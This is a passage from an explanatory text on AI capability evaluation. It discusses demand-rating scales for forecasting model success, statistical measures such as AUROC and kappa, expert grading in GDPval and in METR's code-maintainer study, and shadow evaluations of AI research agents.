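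In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, which reduces the shortage of tasks above 16 hours. But the relationship between human time and difficulty needs to be checked again for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it may be unusually flat or steep beyond the range METR had covered, as it was between 2 and 30 minutes.

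METR also included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a person can design a useful evaluation within a week, a model with a one-week horizon should be able to do so at least half the time. The result suggests that forecasts from automatically graded tasks did not carry over to this kind of work, although only METR's staff judged the evaluations.

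## Predicting results from what a task demands

METR's time horizon predicts success only from how long a task takes a skilled person, which leaves out much of what makes the task hard for a model. An evaluator can instead rate each task for several demands, such as logical reasoning or medical knowledge, and estimate what level of each demand a system can handle. Comparing a task's ratings with those estimates gives a forecast for any task that someone can rate, even if no system has attempted it.

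In 1973 Gerhard Fischer published the *linear logistic test model*, which calculates the difficulty of a test item as a weighted sum of the demands it makes. A tester can use it to predict the difficulty of items that nobody has taken, but it estimates only one overall ability for each person. In 2023 John Burden and colleagues used Bayesian statistics to infer several abilities of an AI agent, such as navigation and vision, from features of the tasks it passed and failed. If an agent found large objects at any distance but missed small ones nearby, for example, such a model would give it a low estimate for vision, not navigation. However, experts had to write the model and rate every task.

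### Rating the questions

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales they had written. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. Zhou and colleagues call these two "extraneous" because they can make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. They separately score how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

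Each scale runs from 0, for questions that don't require the ability, to "5+". Its rubric describes every level and gives three examples of each. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues based the levels on how rare success is among people. At level 3, a group of 1,000 people should have at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly, which means about three people in 1,000 could do it. Each further level makes success about ten times rarer.

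GPT-4o applied the rubrics to all the questions. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample separately and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The check covered only 50 questions per scale, and some of the agreement was easy to reach. On the scale for understanding other minds, for instance, the people and GPT-4o both gave 27 of the 50 questions a zero. Agreement also shows only that GPT-4o applies the rubrics as people do, not that the rubrics list the right demands.

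The ratings can reveal both basic faults in a test. One benchmark of civil service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that its questions also rate high on most of the other scales, which is a source of construct-irrelevant variance. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of levels, so they leave out the harder part of what they are meant to measure.

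### One system and one question

To estimate a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues sort the questions by their level on that scale. At each level, they keep only the questions that score no higher on any other scale, so that other demands don't dominate the result. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the system's success rates. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

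For Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta, this left 3,785 questions on the natural-science scale and gave an ability of 4.3. The model answered 62% of these questions correctly. Adding many more level-5 questions would lower that score below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other systems to the study wouldn't change the estimate either, though in factor analysis it could change the factors.

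The table below uses one of the rated questions, a medical question about a 58-year-old man. The demands are GPT-4o's ratings, and the natural-science ability is the published estimate for Llama-3.1-405B. The other abilities are invented for this example. The last column gives the chance of success if only that demand mattered, using a standard logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(demand − ability)).

| Scale | Demand | Ability | Chance from this demand alone |
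|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine | 5 | 4.0 | 27% |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 4.3 | 57% |
| Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness | 3 | 5.0 | 88% each |
| Six others, including quantitative reasoning | 2 | 5.0 | 95% each |
| Two others | 1 | 5.0 | 98% each |
| Five others | 0 | 5.0 | 99% each |

The forecast depends on how the demands combine, as it did for agents R and S. Averaging the 18 chances gives 90%, taking the lowest gives 27% and multiplying them all gives 7%. The supplement includes a formula that lies between an ordinary average and a geometric mean and accounts for the chance of guessing correctly. If nobody could guess the answer, this formula gives about 70%.

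In their main method, Zhou and colleagues train a *random forest* for each system, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are a question's 18 ratings and its guessability, and it learns how to combine them from the system's past results instead of using a rule fixed in advance. The forest doesn't use the ability estimates, so accurate forecasts are evidence that the ratings are informative, but only indirect evidence that those estimates are right.

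### AUROC and calibration error

The Brier score combines two qualities of a forecast that Zhou and colleagues report separately. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a forecast ranks questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the system got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

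*Calibration error* measures whether the forecast probabilities are correct on average. The evaluator groups questions with similar forecasts, finds the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

In the transfer example used for the Brier score, the agent completed 32 of the 50 tasks forecast at 70% and 8 of the 50 forecast at 20%. Pairing each of the 40 successes with each of the 60 failures gives 2,400 pairs. The success had the higher forecast in 1,344 pairs and the same forecast as the failure in 912. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (1,344 + 456)/2,400, or 0.75. The actual success rates of 64% and 16% were 6 and 4 points below the forecasts, so the calibration error is 0.05. Forecasting 40% for every task would have given no calibration error, but an AUROC of only 0.5.

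### How well the forecasts transferred

Zhou and colleagues tested forecasts for 15 language models on questions left out of the training. They left out random questions first, then whole tasks (out of 63) and finally whole benchmarks. They compared the demand ratings with two baselines, a random forest that receives a numerical summary of the question's words and a small Llama model that they trained to predict success from the full text. In the table's averages, more accurate systems count for more.

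| Withheld | Demand ratings: AUROC (calibration error) | Word summary | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

These figures are from the 2025 preprint. The supplement to the *Nature* version gives AUROCs of 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the demand ratings, so the main result barely changed. The supplement also reports that ratings by another model, DeepSeek-V3, gave nearly the same accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.739 on withheld benchmarks.

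The trained Llama ranked random questions as well as the demand ratings did, but its calibration error was about four times as large. The ratings ranked questions better only when the questions were less familiar, so an evaluator who looked only at AUROC on random questions would have missed that advantage. The word summary did worse than chance on withheld benchmarks, probably because it had learned which words went with easy or hard benchmarks.

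The ratings transferred much less well for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AUROC was 0.13 to 0.14 lower on withheld benchmarks than on random questions for five of the six reasoning models, and 0.08 lower for the smallest. For the nine non-reasoning models, it was 0.03 to 0.09 lower.

A simpler baseline in the supplement makes this more worrying. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained a random forest on that rating alone. Its AUROC was 0.729 on random questions and 0.699 on withheld benchmarks. (Two supplement captions seem to swap the labels for withheld tasks and withheld benchmarks, but the other figure, 0.704, is almost the same.) On withheld benchmarks, the full set of ratings averaged 0.77 for the nine models that don't reason at length, compared with 0.68 for the single difficulty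 rating. For the six reasoning models, the averages were 0.70 and 0.69. So for reasoning models, which developers now mostly build, the full demand profile of a question from a new benchmark was hardly better for predicting results than a rough difficulty rating.

### Thin data or a missing demand

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to thin data. Six levels on each of 18 scales give about 100 trillion possible combinations, and 20 benchmarks contain very few of them. Some benchmarks, such as one on chemistry, have combinations of demands that hardly occur elsewhere, so withholding one of these left the forest with little to learn from. Zhou and colleagues also had few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. They expect that better coverage would raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level they found on familiar ones.

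The other possible explanation is that the scales omit something that affects success. Thin data violates the condition for transfer that the old tasks cover the levels found in the new ones, while a missing scale violates the condition that the list of demands is complete. More data would fix the first problem but would fix the second only by chance.

A shortage of hard questions can't explain much of the difference between reasoning models and the rest. GPT-4o answered 71% of all the questions correctly, and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 answered 70%. The predictor therefore had about as many failures to learn from for each model, yet AUROC fell by 0.06 for GPT-4o and by 0.14 for the reasoning model. The questions and ratings were identical for both, so a shortage of hard questions would have to lower AUROC much more for the reasoning model. That could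 happen if the reasoning model's failures are concentrated in rare combinations of demands, but the published results don't establish that they are.

Zhou and colleagues take the low calibration error as a sign that the data, not the method, are the main problem, but calibration error can also stay low when a demand is missing. Suppose a forest gives each of 100 questions a 60% chance of success. Half of them have a hidden demand that cuts the true chance to 30%, and the other half have a true chance of 90%. The system will succeed on about 60, as forecast, even though the forest can't tell the two halves apart.

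A further test in the supplement used only the five most useful scales plus guessability. AUROC was 0.811 on random questions and 0.742 on withheld benchmarks, so the discarded scales had helped on familiar benchmarks but added almost nothing on new ones. Five scales have only 7,776 combinations, so the data covered them far more densely, yet accuracy on new benchmarks didn't improve. This is some evidence that thin data isn't the whole explanation. But the forest still had only 19 benchmarks to learn from each time, and it might have been able to use the discarded scales if the data had been more varied.

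An evaluator could match questions to test whether the forecasts fail because of thin data or a missing demand. For each question in a withheld benchmark, the evaluator looks for questions in other benchmarks with the same ratings on all 18 scales and the same guessability, then compares the system's success rates on the two sets. If thin data is the problem, the rates should agree wherever a match exists, and the forecasts should fail mainly where there is none. If a demand is missing, the rates should differ even among matched questions. Suppose that, across 400 matched pairs, the system succeeds on 70% of the familiar questions and 50% of the withheld ones. The 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so thin data could not account for it. This part of the experiment needs only existing ratings and results.

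A gap could still arise simply because the benchmarks grade answers differently or because the levels are too coarse, since two questions rated 5+ can differ enormously. After checking for both, the evaluator could write pairs of questions that have identical ratings but differ in a suspected demand, such as how many intermediate results the system has to carry forward. If success drops only when that demand rises, it should have its own scale. Adding the scale should then improve forecasts for benchmarks that weren't used to identify it.

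To test the thin-data explanation, researchers can write new questions that fill the gaps around a withheld benchmark, without using that benchmark as a source. If AUROC on the benchmark then rises from 0.75 to about 0.84, Zhou and colleagues were right.

### Applying the scales to agents and research

All 15 models are now old. The strongest, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Because it missed so few, its estimated abilities depend partly on an assumption. When fitting each curve, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. An estimated ability of 7 or 8 therefore extrapolates beyond what the questions tested. The researchers propose a second rubric that would spread the questions now rated 5+ over levels from 5 to 10+, but this would help only with a supply of much harder questions.

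The questions are also text with answers that a program or language model can mark, and few resemble an agent's work. A question's demands are mostly fixed, so someone can rate them before any system attempts it. In a research project, many demands depend on what the agent decides to do. It might choose an approach that needs difficult mathematics or a simple experiment that needs less, and a rater who sees only the project's brief can't know which. Tools also change the demands, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses changed the demand for memory.

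The list of abilities comes largely from human psychology, with additions from research on animals and AI, so the dispute over borrowing human taxonomies applies here too. Zhou and colleagues adapted the list for machines and left out working memory because they considered it uninformative about AI systems. That may be reasonable for short questions, where the prompt contains everything the model needs, but it would be a serious omission for long projects, given how much a memory lapse mattered in the App Store run.

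The method can still help with a capability nobody has analysed, because an evaluator can treat each scale as a hypothesis. For example, the draft account of research lists abandoning dead ends as a component. An evaluator could write a rubric for how strongly a project demands it, check that raters agree, and see whether the new scale improves forecasts for withheld kinds of project. If the forecasts don't improve, the component may be unimportant, the rubric may be poor, or the projects may vary too little in that demand to tell.

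### Capability profiles for workplace tasks

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) extends this work to newer models and to memory. Its rubrics cover 18 capabilities concerned with memory, self-control, objects and space, and social life. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both rated the questions, but they disagreed so much about two capabilities that the researchers dropped them. One was prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, which an agent on a long project may well need. A demand can therefore also be left out because raters can't recognise it in short questions.

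Many of the remaining 16 capabilities tended to occur in the same questions, so Prunty and colleagues merged them into eight groups. None of the 19,535 questions in their final set reached level 5 on the merged scales, and few reached level 4.

They then estimated each system's capabilities with an adapted form of Burden's Bayesian method. For each capability a question requires, the model subtracts the demand from the system's capability to get a margin. It then combines the margins and converts the result into a chance of success. A single setting controls how much strengths can offset weaknesses. Suppose a question requires two capabilities and the margins are +2 and −1. Leaving aside a constant, averaging the margins gives a 62% chance of success, using only the lower one gives 27%, and the setting that Prunty and colleagues chose gives 41%.

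Prunty and colleagues chose that setting by simulation. They invented 20 systems with known capabilities, generated answers for them, and checked how well the method recovered the capabilities. With the chosen setting, the correlation between true and estimated values averaged 0.84 across the eight groups. But they used the same equations to generate and analyse the answers, so the test can't show that real systems combine capabilities in this way, as they acknowledge.

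The six real systems were three of Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini. All were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding and weak in reasoning about objects and actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest overall and led most clearly in planning.

Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six broad fields, from warehouses to programming, to find out what their work requires. They kept 410 responses after quality checks. Each person chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18. For each of those five, they then chose the five most important capabilities and divided 100 points among them. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures scored highly for nearly every activity. Employees recruited through companies and people recruited online gave similar answers.

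A system's suitability for an activity is an average of its capabilities, weighted by those points. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash usually came second. When the calculation was changed to let strengths offset weaknesses more or less, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost first place on only one activity, at the most extreme setting. Since the ranking hardly changed between activities, an employer choosing between these systems would have learned almost as much from one overall score. The profiles help more in deciding which activities to try first. Combining suitability with each activity's importance put research, administration and data analysis at the top.

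The points measure how important a capability is to an activity, not how much of it the activity demands. Language is essential for both answering routine emails and drafting a treaty, so a system would get the same language score for both even if it could manage only the emails. Employees may also leave out abilities they use without noticing, and they describe what the work demands of a person, while an AI system may do it differently. Prunty and colleagues profiled the models without the tools and external memory an agent would have at work, and they did not compare the suitability scores with how well any system did the job. An employer could use the scores to decide which tasks to pilot, but not to predict how often a system will succeed in the pilot.

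## Comparing scores with expert judgement

When no program can grade the work, as with a research paper or a legal memo, evaluators usually turn to people who do that work. These experts can judge whether the test tasks represent the capability, grade what an AI system produces, or forecast how well it will do. Being good at one of these is only weak evidence of being good at another. A surgeon may know which operations a surgery test should include, but disagree with colleagues about how well an operation went and be unable to predict how well a robot would perform it.

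### Judging whether the tasks represent the capability

An expert's opinion of a set of tasks is evidence because the expert has seen far more of the work than any test contains. It counts for more if the experts judge the tasks separately, work from a written definition of the capability, and did not write the tasks themselves. In 1975 Lawshe proposed a measure for such panels, the *content validity ratio*. Each expert says whether a task is essential. The ratio is the number who say yes minus half the panel size, all divided by half the panel size. If nine of ten experts call a task essential, it scores (9 − 5)/5, or 0.8. The ratio covers only tasks already written, so the panel should also list work that the tasks leave out.

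OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), had an unusually thorough review of this kind. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and about five on average. Experts rated the 220 tasks that OpenAI later published at 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represent the occupation. High ratings were to be expected, because most reviewers came from the same pool as the task writers and sent tasks back for revision until they were satisfied.

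The ratings also apply to each task separately. Patwardhan and colleagues compare the published set with 1,470 tasks listed in the US Department of Labor's occupational database, and the set covers 208 of them, or 14%. A test can therefore consist entirely of representative tasks and still leave out most of a job. GDPval also systematically excludes work that depends heavily on unwritten know-how, proprietary software or communication with other people.

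Experts can also overlook a demand that gives people little trouble. GDPval's instructions supply the full context, which a professional might already know or get from a colleague. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An accountant could correctly call the original request realistic without noticing that it spared the AI this difficulty. To find such demands, evaluators need experiments on AI systems as well as expert judgement.

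### Measuring agreement between graders

A grade is evidence if the grader can tell good work from bad. One early check is whether two experts who grade the same work separately agree. The raw agreement rate can mislead, because two graders who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they decide at random. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for chance agreement.

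Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, provide data for an example. In 2014 they chaired NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. These are the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
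| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 22 + 101 = 123 papers, or 74.1%. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%. If they had decided independently of each other and of the papers' quality, both would have accepted 0.259 × 0.265, or 6.9%, and both would have rejected 0.741 × 0.735, or 54.5%. Chance alone would thus have produced 61.3% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

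kappa = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The committees were therefore a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a much weaker result than 74% suggests.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Chance would have given 35.1%, so kappa was about 0.34. Excluding the 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews lowers kappa to about 0.31. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Many of these disagreements were mild. The 2021 disagreement rate drops to 16.0% if an ordinary acceptance and a rejection count as agreement whenever at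 least one committee had marked its decision as borderline.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Graders of AI work could make a similar mistake by rewarding polished writing. In a person's report, careful writing is some evidence of careful research, because the same person did both. A language model can write fluently about an experiment that it ran badly, so a cue that experts have long relied on may no longer be reliable.

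Evaluators need evidence besides the graders' opinions to check whether scores are accurate. Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often papers had been cited seven years after review. Review scores had almost no correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05), and a correlation of 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones.

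That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers. Nearly all the accepted papers had high scores, and correlations shrink when scores vary little. Citations also depend on a paper's topic and publicity. Still, the results give more reason to trust experts when they say a piece of work clearly fails than when they rank several good pieces.

Evaluators can also slip human work of known quality into the set the experts grade. The share that passes is a *human baseline* for the graders and shows how strict they are.

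### METR's study of code maintainers

OpenAI found that some of the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified reject valid fixes. In March 2026, METR published a study of the opposite problem, in which a change passes the tests but the software's maintainers would not accept it.

METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them the source of any change.

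The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. All the human changes had previously been merged, so the 32% rejection rate reflects how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems, while maintainers accepted about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. The 31 failed changes covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one of those problems.

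Dividing by the human baseline assumes that maintainers reject good AI work as often as good human work, and that they never accept bad work. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, instead of 50%. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes, with a 95% interval from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate could be from 43% to 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers recognised some of the old human changes, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted rates for AI are too low.

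Maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests mainly because the changes did not properly fix the bug, broke other code, or had quality problems, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without working properly. On many problems where earlier models had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's changes fell short only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

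How much of the gap between test scores and expert judgement counts against the benchmark depends on the claim about the model. If the claim is that the model can fix bugs, a breach of a project's style rules is irrelevant, but a fix that doesn't work is a failure the tests missed. If the claim is that the model can do the job of a maintainer's colleague, both matter, and the tests measure too little of the claimed ability (construct underrepresentation).

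METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers. The models had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and better prompting might have solved many of the quality problems. Maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI changes. Acceptance seemed to improve 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, but METR considers this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

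The study also had few maintainers. Only one reviewed each change, so we can't calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so we can't separate the project's standards from that person's own. For the models METR tested, the gap is too large for most of these limitations to explain, but newer models may write better code.

### Blind comparisons in GDPval

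METR needed a baseline because maintainers judged each change against their own standard. Comparing two pieces of work side by side largely removes that need, since a strict grader is strict about both. In GDPval, a professional from the relevant occupation sees the request, its files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranks them. The main result is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work beats or ties with a human expert's. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, at 47.6%. For each task, Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model and had three people grade each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

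Comparing two pieces of work doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. The researchers asked other experts to rate work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison. About 29% of these ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the new grader preferred GPT-5's work. An employer who wants to know whether the work is usable would learn more by asking a question like the one METR asked maintainers.

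The blinding was also imperfect. Grok sometimes named itself and Claude often wrote in the first person, so an expert with strong views about AI could have guessed which work to mark down.

Since expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5. Both the human and the automated grader give the AI's work 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Agreement on a piece of work is 1 minus the difference between the two grades, so a win and a tie score 0.5. Average agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

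Part of each figure is due to chance, so the five-point gap is more significant than it sounds. If wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties, random grading would give 50%. Experts would then be 21 points above chance and the automated grader 16, so the grader's agreement above chance would be about a quarter lower than the experts'. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is less directly applicable to three ordered grades, but Cohen published a weighted kappa for ordered grades in 1968, and a version of it would suit these data.

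Average agreement can also hide a bias that affects comparisons between developers. The automated grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers cite evidence that models often favour their own answers. The grader also could not reliably score 12 of the 220 published tasks, including some that needed internet access or a programming language other than Python, and OpenAI still recommends using human experts for grading.

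More recent models give similar results. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of GDPval comparisons. Google's model matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 84%). That may be as good as agreement between experts, but the sample is too small to tell. The three models could also agree with one another because they share preferences that experts do not.

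### Shadow evaluations of AI research

GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, so they cannot show whether an agent can work out for itself how to answer a research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with shadow evaluations, which gave an agent the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The researchers who wrote the papers set out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped to set the budgets and reviewed the agent's work.

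The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, had six days for each question, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for experiments, and open web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

Some of the work was good. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem without help. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures:

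- *Judging what counts as good research.* The agents drew broad conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked data.
- *Responding creatively to problems.* The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.
- *Backtracking.* Neither agent abandoned its whole approach and started again. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
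- *Managing resources.* Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.
- *Following instructions.* Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a limit of nine.

The researchers then gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. This agent used real data more than the first agent had, but it also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

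The second run helps to rule out the harness as the main cause. A software fault had forced OpenClaw to reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times. Each reset lost some of the agent's working memory, which could explain forgotten instructions. But Kirgis and colleagues note that the agent with fewer resets did no better, and the agent in Codex had many of the same failures.

### Unblinded authors or unstable peer review

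The authors who graded the papers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own answers to the research questions. Some were also co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But months of work on the same question helped the graders see faults that another reader might miss. One objected that the agent had concluded that no warning signal inside the model could work after trying a few that failed.

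Blind peer review would remove the authors' stake in the result, but the NeurIPS experiments show that its decisions are inconsistent. In 2021, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. If both of the graded papers had been good enough to accept, and the graders had been as inconsistent as those committees, both papers would still have been rejected 26% of the time. The verdicts alone are therefore weak evidence. The very low scores and specific faults that others can check are stronger evidence.

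A single acceptance can mislead too. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. A developer who submitted ten such papers would have an 80% chance of at least one acceptance, and might announce only that one. The chance would be lower for papers as poor as these two. In an earlier project, three papers from the AI Scientist-v2 system went through blind review at a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. That result is easier to interpret because the number of attempts is public.

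A better design would have outside specialists score the agent's paper mixed in with human papers on the same question, including some by researchers who also had only six days. Without that baseline, nobody knows what score the authors would give a competent person's rushed work.

Two failures are also too few to estimate a success rate well. At 95% confidence, the agent could still succeed on up to 78% of such questions. The researchers chose questions that call for creativity, so the results may not apply to more routine research. The study is mainly useful for showing where the work went wrong.

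### What the failures suggest about research ability

The agents did well at engineering and proposed sensible first hypotheses, two of the five components in the draft account of research. The authors found serious faults in the other three: interpreting results, abandoning dead ends and judging when work is good enough. Excellent engineering did not make up for these faults, which counts against a structure where strength in one component compensates for weakness in another. The two results fit either a bottleneck, where the weakest component limits performance, or a product of the components.

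The component "abandoning dead ends" probably needs to be split into two abilities, knowing how much evidence is enough to drop an idea and recognising that the whole project needs a new start. The agents gave up promising hypotheses too early, after small, inconclusive experiments, yet kept working on a weak overall approach for days. The draft's warning sign was an agent that spends its entire budget on variations of a failed approach, but these agents failed in a similar way with most of their credits left.

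The draft omitted managing a budget and keeping to instructions over several days. These are among the abilities that researchers take for granted and leave out of interviews.

The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later raised, so the agents may struggle less with noticing a problem than with knowing what to do about it. This is uncertain because every draft was poor, and a reviewer that rejected all papers regardless of quality would have looked just as perceptive. The evaluators could test the AI reviewers on both good and bad human-written papers.

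The co-authors disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or sticking to an early belief, and the logs are consistent with all three. To distinguish between them, evaluators could give an agent one missing component at a time, as in the example of agent R. A researcher could tell the agent only when to start over in one version, and supply a new idea without saying when to use it in another. Evaluators should also let the agent report that it has no publishable result, because this study's requirement to produce a paper may have pushed the agents towards writing up negative findings.

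### Forecasting how AI systems will do

An expert's forecast is evidence if similar forecasts by that expert have proved accurate. Knowing the work well doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that authors at NeurIPS 2021 gave their own papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only about 26% of papers. Forecasting an AI system's results is even harder, because people who do a job learn which parts other people get wrong, and the AI may get different parts wrong.

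Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy before showing them any results. Of the eleven who answered the question about how the agents might fail, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. Instead, the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one fault in the harness, which the researchers had to fix.

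The same group predicted the agents' judgement more accurately. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did. The median forecast gave a paper a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. The two rejections are consistent with that forecast, since two independent papers with a 30% chance each would both fail 49% of the time.

Professional forecasters made a larger error in predicting a benchmark score. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had them predict the best result on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. Their median forecast was 12.7%, but the best model reached 50.3%. They had forecasting experience but did not specialize in mathematics or AI, so neither kind of expertise is a safeguard by itself. Two errors are too few to show how often experts are wrong, but the experts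 underestimated AI both times.

Evaluators can make forecasts more useful by asking for probabilities on many separate questions before a run, then comparing the forecasts' Brier score with that of a simple baseline. Asking about each component also helps. The collaborators were too pessimistic about engineering but largely right about judgement, and a single forecast of overall success would have hidden this difference.

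## Comparing scores with outcomes outside the test

Experts can agree on how good a piece of work is and still be wrong about how it will turn out. A maintainer may approve a software fix that crashes in use, and a reviewer may reject a paper that other researchers later build on. To find out whether scores predict success, an evaluator needs a criterion outside the test. Personnel psychologists call the difficulty of finding a good one the *criterion problem*.

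### Choosing a criterion

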